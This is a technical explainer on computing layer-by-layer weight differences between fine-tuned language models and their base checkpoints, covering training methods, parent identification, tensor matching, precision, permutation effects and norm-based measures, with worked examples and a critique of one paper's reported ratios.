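# Weight differences between fine-tuned language models and their base models, layer by layer

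## What a weight difference is and which kinds of training produce one

A weight difference is the result of subtracting one neural network's weights, the numbers it stores, from another's. With language models, the weights subtracted are usually those of a base model, which a developer has trained on a very large body of text, and the other network is a model that someone made by training the base model further. If the two have the same architecture, every weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and the subtraction gives the net change from the further training.

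People usually compare a model's weights with those of its base after downloading the model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, where its page describes it as a fine-tune of a well-known base that can also be downloaded. That description comes from the uploader. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a metadata field called base_model names the parent (or several parents, for a merge), and the site infers whether the relation is "finetune", "adapter", "merge" or "quantized" unless the uploader sets it by hand. Someone with both sets of weights can also check whether the difference between them looks like the result of the claimed training. The starting weights are called the base checkpoint, and any model trained from them, whatever the method, is called a derivative.

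### The parts of a decoder transformer

Most open language models are decoder transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix maps each token to a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, with the same structure. An output head then turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Some models use the same matrix for the embedding and the output head.

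Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, using four matrices. The query projection acts on the current position, and the key projection acts on each position it might draw on. The match between query and key determines how much that earlier position contributes. The value projection produces the content of that contribution, and the output projection maps the resulting mixture back to the layer's main vector. The MLP has three matrices. The gate and up projections each map the vector to a wider one. The layer applies a smooth non-linear function to the gate's result, multiplies the two wide vectors entry by entry, and uses the down projection to return to the original width. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, give formulas for all seven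 matrices and list Qwen, LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma among the families with this design. Each of the seven kinds of matrix is a module.

The remaining weights are short vectors. Normalisation weights rescale the numbers going into each block, and in some models bias vectors add a constant to a projection's output. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) reports 291 separate arrays of weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Its 32 layers have seven matrices each, which account for 224 of the arrays, and two normalisation vectors each, which account for another 64. The other three are the embedding, the final normalisation and the output head. Qwen2.5-7B has fewer layers (28) but more arrays (339), because its query, key and value projections each have a bias. Some newer models also contain modules that the list of seven matrices does not cover, such as Mamba layers (an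 alternative to attention) or sets of expert networks.

### The delta and the delta profile

For one matrix, the delta ΔW is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. Real matrices have millions of entries, but a 2×2 matrix is enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Base W | Derivative W′ | ΔW = W′ − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.09 | 0.03, 0.04 |
| Row 2 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

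The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the length of the vector you get by putting all the entries in one list. Here the norm of ΔW is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the norm of W is 0.5. The relative change is the ratio of the two, 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percent. Two of the four entries differ, so the changed fraction is one half.

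The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for describing the shape of the change, which its size leaves out. It splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Each piece multiplies the input's component along its input direction by its strength and outputs the result along its output direction. The strengths are called singular values, listed by convention in descending order, and the directions are called singular vectors. The ΔW above has a single piece, with input direction (0.6, 0.8), output direction (1, 0) and strength 0.05. The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with non-zero strength, so this ΔW has rank one. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can have a rank of up to 4,096.

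The saved delta can differ from the update that the training software computed, because computers round the numbers they store. Most open checkpoints use bfloat16, or bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps 7 bits for the fraction, giving between two and three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 values grows with the size of the number. An update of 0.0005 is lost on saving if the weight is near 0.35, where the gap is about 0.002, but survives if the weight is near 0.01, where the gap is about 0.00006. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) distinguishes the trained update from the "served change" that remains in the stored weights, and measures how closely their directions agree. Someone who has only the two checkpoints can see only the served change.

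A delta profile is a table with one or more such measurements for every layer and module. For Llama-3.1-8B, the relative change alone fills a grid of 32 rows and 7 columns. (One can also string all the deltas of a model together into a single long vector, known as a task vector, to compare whole fine-tunes.)

### What each kind of training optimises

A training run's objective is the quantity it is meant to raise or lower. The choice of objective is largely independent of the choice of which weights can change. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a family of mathematical models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes the weight updates of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in one form. The methods differ in where the training text comes from and in a coefficient that sets how strongly each token's probability should go up or down. This form doesn't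 restrict the update to particular matrices, so every module can change under any of these objectives unless the trainer freezes some of them.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, often whole dialogues. The objective raises the probability of each response token given the prompt and the response so far, and in the common form from *DeepSeekMath* the coefficient is 1 for every token. Full SFT can change every weight, including those in the embedding and normalisation layers, so the delta has as many entries as the model has weights. Partial SFT, such as training only the last two layers, leaves a delta of exactly zero everywhere else. Training a small model on a larger model's long written-out reasoning, often called distillation, is also SFT, even if the model's page uses another name.

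LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts the form of the change and leaves the objective open. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original matrix W and train two thin matrices beside it, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the layer computes with

W + (α/r)BA

where α is a constant that scales the update. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the run begins exactly at the base checkpoint. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. The product BA can never have a rank above r, however long the run lasts. (The delta in the table would need only r = 1, with B as the column (1, 0), A as the row (0.03, 0.04) and α = 1.) Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and kept the MLP frozen, but the method works on any subset, and the modules outside that subset do not change. The trainer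 can then publish A and B alone as a small adapter file, in which case there is nothing to subtract, or add the product into W and save a checkpoint that looks like any other.

Continued pretraining trains the model on new text with the original pretraining objective, next-token prediction. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) distinguishes it from fine-tuning by the data used. Continued pretraining uses unlabelled text from a particular domain or a more recent period, while fine-tuning uses labelled examples of a task. All weights are normally trainable. Adding tokens for a new language also enlarges the embedding and the output head, so those matrices no longer have the same shape as the base model's.

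Trainers also choose different learning rates, which scale the size of each update. Pretraining usually ends at a low rate. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) investigates raising it again at the start of the new run, whereas the recipe in *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) starts from the final pretraining rate, 0.000045, and only lowers it. Two models correctly labeled "continued pretraining" may therefore have been trained with updates of quite different sizes.

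Preference training works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to such pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can replace both steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises, over all pairs,

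−log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here y₊ and y₋ are the preferred and rejected answers, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the SFT model the run starts from. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the reference and the rejected one loses it. The constant β controls how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference. DPO can train all weights or, with LoRA, only an adapter.

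Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model according to scores for answers the model itself wrote. The scores may come from a reward model or from an automatic check, for instance of a mathematical result. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares an answer's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it. Once the ratio of the two leaves a narrow band around 1 in the direction the score favours, for example by rising above 1.2 for a good answer, moving it further no longer improves the objective. PPO also trains a value function, typically a second network of similar size, to estimate the expected score.

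Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does not use PPO's value function. It samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and training makes the first and last more likely and the other two less likely. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, PPO keeps the current model, the reference model and the value function in memory, while GRPO keeps only the first two. The current model is the one that matters for a delta, since the developer releases that copy.

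Both DPO and the usual forms of RL for language models keep the model close to a reference model. RL does this with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Both methods constrain output probabilities, but neither objective includes a term for the distance between the weights, so only measurement can show whether the weight difference is small after training.

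### Deltas that sum several stages

Released models have often been through more than one kind of training. The Olmo 3 models of the Allen Institute for AI are unusually well documented. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a base model with three stages of its own: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected data, and an extension to longer texts. The Think version then goes through SFT, DPO and RL, in that order, while the RL-Zero version goes from the base straight into RL. For Think, the delta against the base is therefore a sum:

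ΔW(total) = ΔW(SFT) + ΔW(DPO) + ΔW(RL)

Deltas from successive training stages add entry by entry, but their norms don't add. Suppose SFT produced the delta in the table and a later stage added −0.03 and 0 to the first row. The first row's total would be 0 and 0.04, and the norm would be 0.04, smaller than the 0.05 from SFT alone. The Olmo team published the intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can compute the delta for each stage. Many other developers release only a first and a last checkpoint, and some models, such as Qwen 3 32B, have no public base.

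Subtracting the wrong base also adds terms to the sum. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares released checkpoints across training stages, notes such a case in the InternLM2 family. The SFT version's model card lists InternLM2-Base as its parent, but the developer also released internlm2-7b, which had additional pretraining and is easy to mistake for the base because of its name. Subtracting internlm2-7b mixes the difference between it and InternLM2-Base into the apparent effect of SFT.

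### From weights to behaviour

A profile shows where the weights changed and by how much, and the SVD gives some information about the shape of the change. This is often enough to notice that a change does not fit the claimed training, such as MLP deltas in a model whose card describes LoRA on attention only. For this reason, researchers have tried using profiles to test for tampering. A profile alone is not enough to determine what the model now does.

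A large delta can leave a model's function unchanged. The wide vector inside an MLP has thousands of entries, and their order is arbitrary. Wang points out that shuffling the rows of the gate and up projections, and the columns of the down projection in the same way, gives a block that computes the same function. But subtracting the original weights from the shuffled ones would compare each row with the row of an unrelated entry, so the delta would be very large.

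A small delta doesn't imply a small effect either, because the effect depends on the inputs. In the two-by-two example, an input of length one along (0.6, 0.8) shifts the matrix's output by 0.05, the most that any input of that length can, while an input along (0.8, −0.6) doesn't shift it, because 0.03 × 0.8 and 0.04 × 0.6 cancel. The inputs a layer receives depend on the text and on all the layers before it, so finding out what they are requires running the model.

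## Preparing the two checkpoints for comparison

Most mistakes in comparing weights happen before the subtraction. Software will subtract any two arrays of the same shape, so it reports no error if the models are the wrong pair, or if they are the right pair but their rows are in a different order. The steps, in order, are to find the fine-tuned model's immediate parent, match the tensors (the separate arrays of weights in a checkpoint), convert both models to the same number format, merge any adapter, and subtract.

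### Finding the immediate parent

A model's immediate parent is the checkpoint from which its last training run started, and it is often not the model's best-known ancestor. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on text from its much larger R1 model. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and DeepSeek's model card both give its base as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, although the name suggests Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the Qwen2.5-Math base models by continuing to pretrain the Qwen2.5 base models on over a trillion tokens of mathematical text, as described in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists five models that other developers made from the distilled model with RL, including DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview.

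| Model | Immediate parent | Training in between |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Continued pretraining, over 1 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on 800,000 examples |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL (GRPO) on mathematics |

Subtracting Qwen2.5-1.5B from the distilled model would combine the changes in the first two rows, and the first is so much larger that it would hide the second. Wang measured the cosine similarity between Qwen2.5 base models and four Math and Coder derivatives, treating each matrix as a long vector, so that 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The averages ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, compared with more than 0.99 for ordinary instruct models. When two matrices have equal norms, the relative change is √(2(1 − cosine)), so a cosine of 0.7 means a relative change of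 77 percent. If SFT then moved the matrix by another 3 percent in an unrelated direction, the total would be √(0.77² + 0.03²), which is still 77 percent. The signs of subtracting the wrong base are a delta far too large for the claimed training and, if you have several fine-tunes of the same parent, nearly identical deltas.

Papers sometimes name a model's parent ambiguously or incorrectly. Zhu and colleagues report that 2.8 percent of the distilled model's weights equal those of its base, but they call the base "Qwen-1.5B", which could be either candidate. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, gives Qwen2.5-Math-14B as the parent of the 14-billion-parameter distilled model. DeepSeek's own table lists Qwen2.5-14B, and Yang and colleagues released Math models only with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Guessing from sibling models is also unreliable, because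 DeepSeek started its 8-billion-parameter Llama version from a base model and its 70-billion-parameter version from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained.

To isolate the changes RL made to a model that had already gone through SFT, the final model must be compared with its SFT checkpoint. Subtracting the base model instead gives the combined change from both stages. Klear-Reasoner-8B, a model for mathematics and code, has public checkpoints from both its SFT and RL stages. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT left 0.6 percent of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base unchanged, and that RL then left 69.5 percent of the SFT model's weights unchanged. Subtracting Qwen3-8B-Base from the final model would still show a change in nearly every weight, because most of the weights that RL didn't change had already been changed by SFT.

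Names can also wrongly suggest that one checkpoint was trained from the other. Developers trained UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT and UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL separately from Qwen3-14B-Base, although the names look like consecutive stages. Subtracting the first from the second gives the RL delta minus the SFT delta, rather than the change from a single training run.

Sometimes the exact parent is not public. Yang and colleagues report that the older Qwen2-Math models started from intermediate checkpoints of Qwen2. Subtracting the published Qwen2 weights from those of Qwen2-Math therefore gives the change from mathematical training minus the change from the general model's training after the two split. The best option in such cases is to use the nearest public ancestor and state which training stages the delta contains.

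### Matching the tensors

Most current checkpoints use the safetensors format. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes how each file opens with a header that gives every tensor's name, shape, number type and position. You can therefore compare the two lists of names and shapes before loading any weights. Any name that appears in only one checkpoint needs an explanation. The names may differ by a harmless prefix, or one model may store the query, key and value matrices as a single fused array that needs splitting.

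Tensors should be matched by name, never by their position in the file. The gate and up projections have the same shape, as do the key and value projections in most models, so mixing them up causes no error. The mistake is still visible in the relative change. Two unrelated matrices with equal norms have a cosine similarity near 0, which gives a relative change near √2, or 141 percent. If a module shows about 1.4 in every layer while its neighbours show a few percent, it has almost certainly been compared with the wrong tensor.

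Some models use one matrix as both the embedding and the output head, and their files store it only once. PyTorch's *qwen2_5_1_5b_base*, a documentation page for the torchtune training library, notes that Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters tie the two by default. If a fine-tune unties them, its file contains an output head, but the parent's file has no matrix of that name. The parent's embedding should be subtracted from this head, since the parent used the same matrix for both. A script that skips unmatched names would leave a trained matrix out of the profile, and one that treats the head as new would make an ordinary fine-tune appear to have an added component.

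The config files usually show whether a model ties its embeddings. They are worth checking in any case, because according to the same page, base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 differ slightly in architecture at most sizes, and DeepSeek states that it slightly changed the configs and tokenizers of its distilled models. File size is also a useful hint, since with 150,000 tokens and vectors of 1,500 numbers, a separate head adds 225 million weights, or 450 megabytes in bf16.

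Developers also tend to pad the vocabulary, rounding the number of embedding rows up to a multiple of 64 or 128 for the hardware's sake. The extra rows belong to no token. If the padding differs between the two models, compare only the tokens they share, and match these by their text, because a changed tokenizer can move a token to another row. Misaligned rows push the relative change of the embedding and head towards 1.4 while all the layers look normal. (Rows for newly added tokens have nothing to match and need separate treatment.)

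### Converting, merging and subtracting

Wang converted all weights to float32 before comparing them. Float32 holds every bf16 value exactly, so the conversion adds no error. The subtraction would usually be accurate enough in bf16, but the sums that follow would not. Just above 256, neighbouring bf16 values are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. A naive running sum of a million ones therefore stops at 256, and a norm computed this way would be far too small.

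Converting to float32 can't restore precision that one of the files has already lost. If the parent is stored in float32 and the derivative in bf16, rounding alone makes almost every weight differ, by a relative change of roughly 0.15 percent, which is enough to hide a light fine-tune. Rounding the parent to bf16 before converting both files to float32 fixes this. Float16 files cause a milder version of the problem because float16 can't represent the smallest bf16 values exactly, so some near-zero weights will differ even without training. Quantized files, which store weights in 8 bits or fewer, add much larger rounding errors and need to be handled separately.

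Many repositories hold only an adapter, which has to be merged into the parent before the comparison. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,742 repositories from Hugging Face, and 388 were small adapter repositories. For LoRA, the merge adds (α/r)BA to each adapted matrix of the parent, preferably in float32. Loading only the parent's weights without merging gives a delta of exactly zero everywhere. Merging the adapter into a checkpoint that already contains it doubles the adapter's delta. Leaving out the factor α/r scales the delta of every adapted module by the same wrong amount. With α = 32 and r = 16, for example, the changes come out at half their true size. Some adapters also contain full copies of retrained modules, often the embedding, which replace the parent's version. Rounding the sum to bf16 before subtracting shows what a user of a merged bf16 file would get.

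After that, one line of code per tensor subtracts the parent's weights from the derivative's. Reversing the order leaves every norm and singular value the same, so the mistake goes unnoticed until someone compares the directions of two fine-tunes and finds them opposed. As a quick test, running the script on two copies of the parent should give zero everywhere.

### Checking that the two models are related

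A file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, is a quick way to find unmodified copies of a model, because identical files have identical hashes. Wang and colleagues counted 1.18 million such copies among 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face. A hash can't be used to check a fine-tune's claimed base, because changing a single bit gives an entirely different hash.

Hashing each tensor separately helps little. Wang found that only 2 of 339 tensors, both small bias vectors, were byte-identical between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version, and none of 291 were between Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version. A model can keep most of its weights unchanged and still have no matching tensors if the changed weights are spread over all the matrices. Matching hashes are still informative. If all of a derivative's MLP matrices are byte-identical to the base's but its attention matrices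 are not, the trainer very probably froze the MLP, and the claimed base is either the true parent or a close relative with the same frozen weights.

The better check is the distribution of the weight differences. Wang and colleagues subtracted Llama-3.1-8B, weight by weight, from three of its fine-tunes, and all three histograms were narrow bell shapes centred on zero. When they subtracted it from three models of the Mistral-7B-v0.3 family, whose architecture is almost the same apart from the embedding and output head, the distributions were much wider and less regular. They also compared the weights bit by bit. Within a family, most of the differing bits were the last ones of the fraction and the sign almost never flipped, while across families the differences were spread almost evenly over all 16 bits, apart from one or two in the exponent.

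The same team turned this into a test that averages the number of differing bits per weight. With a threshold of 4, the test was right in 93.5 percent of cases about whether two models belonged to the same family. When a model card is missing or vague, their system computes this distance to each candidate base with matching shapes and picks the closest. This narrows the search but is weak evidence about the immediate parent, because the closest candidate could be a sibling. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are only about 4 bits apart, right at the threshold.

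Two models can be related even if the distribution is wide. The Math and Coder models' weights have changed a lot from Qwen2.5's, but their average cosines of 0.53 to 0.75 are still well above 0. A cosine near 0 in every large matrix is much stronger evidence of separate origins, unless someone has rearranged the weights.

### Rearranged weights

The order of the entries in an MLP's wide vector is arbitrary, so shuffling them changes the weights but not the function. Wang measured how much this affects a comparison, using one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B with 8,960 such entries. Randomly shuffling the base model's block changed the outputs by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error, but lowered the MLP's cosine similarity with the instruct model from about 1.000 to 0.002, as if the two blocks were unrelated.

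Attention offers the same freedom. It runs as several parallel heads, each with its own slice of the four matrices, and their order is arbitrary. (Many models let a group of query heads share one key and value head, in which case the groups have to move together.) The normalisation weights (in these models, those of a step called RMSNorm) allow a change of scale instead. One can multiply the weight for one channel of the vector by some constant and divide the matching column of the query, key and value matrices by the same constant. Wang applied both changes to one block in each of three instruct models and recorded the average cosine of the attention weights with the base:

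| Block | Unaltered | Heads shuffled | Channels rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, block 14 | 0.9999 | 0.134 | 0.967 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, block 14 | 0.9999 | 0.073 | 0.968 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, block 16 | 0.9994 | 0.152 | 0.943 |

The rescaling used random constants between 0.5 and 2. Its effect on the cosine looks mild, but Wang's distance measure rose by a factor of 7 to 23. The averages include weights that the rescaling leaves unchanged, such as the output projection. For constants drawn evenly from that range, the expected relative change in the query, key and value matrices themselves is about 39 percent, which would look like very heavy training.

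Zhu and colleagues describe another change, which mixes entries instead of moving them. Within each head, one can rotate the output of the value projection by any orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles) and build the reverse rotation into the output projection. Zhu and colleagues rotated or shuffled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training it with RL. In those layers, the positions of the weights that training changed overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap in the untouched layers stayed high.

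Ordinary training doesn't rearrange weights in this way. The eight instruct models in Wang's main comparison all kept average cosines of about 0.99 or more with their bases, which would be impossible if training had shuffled the weights. File conversion can rearrange them, however. Meta's original Llama files and the Hugging Face versions order the rows of the query and key matrices differently, so a comparison across the two formats shows a huge change in exactly those modules. Someone can also reorder weights deliberately to hide where a model came from.

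Singular values help distinguish these cases from real training, because shuffling and rotation don't change them. A matrix with a relative change of 1.4 and the same singular values as the base is almost certainly the base matrix rearranged. Matching each row to its most similar row in the base recovers a shuffle, and a least-squares fit for each head recovers a rotation. Rescaling does change the singular values, but dividing the derivative model's RMSNorm weights by the base model's recovers the scaling constants, at least approximately if training also changed those weights. Once these transformations are undone, subtracting the base weights shows any changes made by training.

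## Measuring how much each matrix has changed

Each matrix's delta, ΔW, is the same size as the matrix, so a profile has to summarize millions of entries in a few numbers. The table below gives the usual formulas for doing this. The matrix has m rows and n columns, and dᵢⱼ is the entry of ΔW in row i and column j. The table's last column applies each formula to the 2×2 example from the first section, where the first row of ΔW is 0.03, 0.04 and the second row is zero.

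| Measure | Formula | 2×2 example |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | ‖ΔW‖ = √(sum of all dᵢⱼ²) | 0.05 |
| Relative change | ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ | 0.1 |
| Root-mean-square (RMS) change | ‖ΔW‖ / √(mn) | 0.025 |
| Mean absolute change | (sum of all abs(dᵢⱼ)) / mn | 0.0175 |
| Largest entry | maximum of abs(dᵢⱼ) | 0.04 |
| Row norms | √(sum of dᵢⱼ² along row i) | 0.05 and 0 |
| Column norms | √(sum of dᵢⱼ² down column j) | 0.03 and 0.04 |
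| Cosine similarity | (sum of all wᵢⱼw′ᵢⱼ) / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖) | 0.997 |
| Changed fraction | (number of non-zero dᵢⱼ) / mn | 0.5 |

### Comparing matrices of different shapes

The Frobenius norm is useful for combining changes across matrices, because squared norms add. The norm for a whole layer is the square root of the sum of its matrices' squared norms, and you can work out what share of the total squared change lies in the MLP. But the norm also grows with the number of entries, so a larger matrix has a larger norm for the same RMS change. If the RMS change is 0.0001, the change to a 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix has a norm of 0.0001 × 4,096 = 0.41, while the change to a 14,336 by 4,096 MLP matrix has a norm of 0.77.

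RMS change corrects for the number of entries, and relative change also accounts for the size of the base weights. The three measures can rank the same modules differently. The shapes below come from Llama-3.1-8B, and the other numbers are invented.

| Module | Shape | Base RMS weight | RMS change | Frobenius norm | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.41 | **1.0%** |
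| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.03 | **0.00015** | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 0.0125 | 0.0001 | **0.77** | 0.8% |

Each measure ranks a different module as the most changed. Relative change is the best default for a profile because it can be compared across modules and across models of different sizes. It is misleading when the base weights are close to zero, as in some bias vectors, because a tiny change can then register as several hundred percent, so RMS change is safer in those cases.

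Mean absolute change can also be compared across matrices of different shapes, and a few large changes affect it less than they affect the RMS change. The ratio of mean absolute change to RMS change gives a rough idea of how evenly the change is spread across entries. It is about 0.8 if the changes follow a bell curve, and 0.1 if 1 percent of the entries changed by equal amounts and the rest did not change.

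*Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues, 2024) used mean absolute change to compare modules in fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B. The team computed it for each row, then mapped the percentage of rows in each matrix that exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 0.000019 for a model trained on Japanese instructions and 0.00001 for one trained on mathematics, so shades can't be compared directly between the two maps. The maps also show a row just under the threshold the same way as an unchanged row, although small changes can matter. When the team reverted rows of the mathematics models to their original values, the models kept their performance gain only if more than 70 to 80 percent of the parameters kept their updates.

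### Rows, columns and single entries

A change confined to a small part of a matrix can have little effect on a measure of the whole matrix. Suppose the query matrix above has an RMS change of 0.0001 in every row except one, where it is 0.001. The norm of the change in that row is ten times that in any other row, but the norm of the change across the whole matrix is only about 1 percent higher than if all the rows had changed equally.

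In PyTorch's usual layout, each row of a matrix produces one entry of the output and each column multiplies one entry of the input. The rows of the query, key and value matrices are therefore grouped by attention head, as are the columns of the output projection. In the embedding, the row norms of the difference show which tokens' vectors changed.

The changed fraction can also be computed by row or column. Zhu and colleagues did this for one attention block at 240, 720 and 1,200 steps of an RL run. More weights had changed at each successive checkpoint, but the highest fractions stayed in the same rows of the query matrix and the same columns of the output projection. A high fraction could come from large updates or from small base weights, which need less movement to change in bf16. The row norms of ΔW help distinguish these causes.

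The largest entry in the difference matrix can reveal isolated edits and file corruption. In a query matrix with an RMS change of 0.0001, a single entry that moved by 0.05 raises the norm from 0.410 to only 0.413. If the other changes follow a bell curve, the largest of the 16.8 million should be around 0.0005, about 100 times smaller than that entry. Rounding can produce milder outliers, because a bf16 weight near 0.3 can only move in steps of about 0.002. Anyone checking the largest entry should therefore compare it with the step size at that weight before treating it as suspicious.

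### Cosine similarity and relative change

The link between cosine similarity and relative change, used above for matrices with equal norms, comes from expanding the squared norm of the difference:

‖ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖W′‖² − 2‖W‖ ‖W′‖ cos

Let r be the relative change and q the ratio of the norms, ‖W′‖/‖W‖. Dividing by ‖W‖² gives

r² = 1 + q² − 2q cos

and when the norms are equal, so that q = 1,

r² = 2(1 − cos)

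| Relative change | Cosine, equal norms |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.99998 |
| 1.5% | 0.9999 |
| 4.5% | 0.9990 |
| 11% | 0.994 |
| 77% | 0.70 |
| 141% | 0 |

The first four rows are average relative changes that Wang reports for instruct models (Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B). The largest change is 18 times the smallest, but the cosines all round to 0.99 or 1.00. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affects the cosine, because for small changes the cosine falls with the square of the change. In float32, a relative change of 0.0002 gives a cosine of exactly 1, so it is better to compute r from the subtraction than from the cosine. Cosine is more useful for large differences, such as those from mismatched tensors or heavy continued pretraining.

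The short formula fails when the norms differ. In the 2×2 example, the fine-tuned matrix's norm is 5 percent larger than the base's, and the short formula gives 0.08 instead of the true relative change of 0.1. In the extreme case, multiplying every weight by 1.1 produces a relative change of 10 percent but leaves the cosine at 1.

Wang gives uniform scaling as an example of a high cosine with a large relative change, and adds that the reverse can also happen. It can't. The general formula can be rewritten as

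r² = (q − cos)² + (1 − cos²)

so for a positive cosine r is never below √(1 − cos²), whatever the norms. A cosine of 0.9, for example, requires a relative change of at least 44 percent.

These conversions apply only to the ordinary cosine. *DOCS* (2025) introduces a different similarity index and reports scores above 0.7 for every matrix in base and instruct pairs from the Yi-1.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 families. Wang's cosines for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B are about 0.998 or higher. These results don't conflict, because the two measures use different scales.

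### Checking which denominator a paper used

Another way to normalise the size of a delta is to divide it by the sum of the two matrices' norms, ‖W‖ + ‖W′‖. The result is the same whichever checkpoint comes first, and it never exceeds 1. When the two norms are equal, it is half the relative change.

Wang's paper appears to contain both versions. The formula it gives divides by the base norm, and the main results fit that formula: a ratio of 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B implies a cosine of 0.999, which is what the paper reports. The experiment with shuffled attention heads doesn't fit. For Qwen2.5-1.5B the cosine there is 0.13 and the ratio 0.65, but a matrix with that cosine must have a relative change of at least 0.99. (The figures are averages over several attention weights. If none of the individual cosines is negative, the lowest possible average is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87, which is still well above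 0.65.)

The table below compares each ratio in the paper with the value calculated from the cosine, assuming equal norms. The first three rows come from the shuffling experiment, and the other rows come from the comparison of Qwen2.5 base models with their specialised derivatives.

| Comparison | Cosine | Implied, base norm | Implied, sum of norms | Ratio in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shuffled | 0.134 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
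| Qwen2.5-7B, shuffled | 0.073 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled | 0.152 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.704 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.526 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.637 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

Only the last row fits dividing by the base norm. The text on the shuffling experiment calls its measure a "symmetric Frobenius ratio", which supports this reading. On a common scale, training moved Coder-7B only slightly farther from its base than Coder-1.5B (roughly 0.83 against 0.72), although the reported ratios (0.83 against 0.36) suggest it moved more than twice as far.

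The same check, comparing the ratio with √(2(1 − cosine)), works for any paper that reports both the ratio and the cosine. If the ratio is about half the computed value, its denominator is probably the sum of the two matrices' norms. If the ratio is close to neither the computed value nor half of it, the norms may differ, or the reported numbers may be averages over modules that changed by very different amounts.

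A different denominator can't explain every discrepancy. Wang's main average for Mistral-7B-v0.3 is 0.006, but it is 0.016 in a later table that is supposed to repeat it. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average falls from 0.156 to 0.122. Computing the profiles of known clean models with your own script is safer than borrowing a threshold from a published table.

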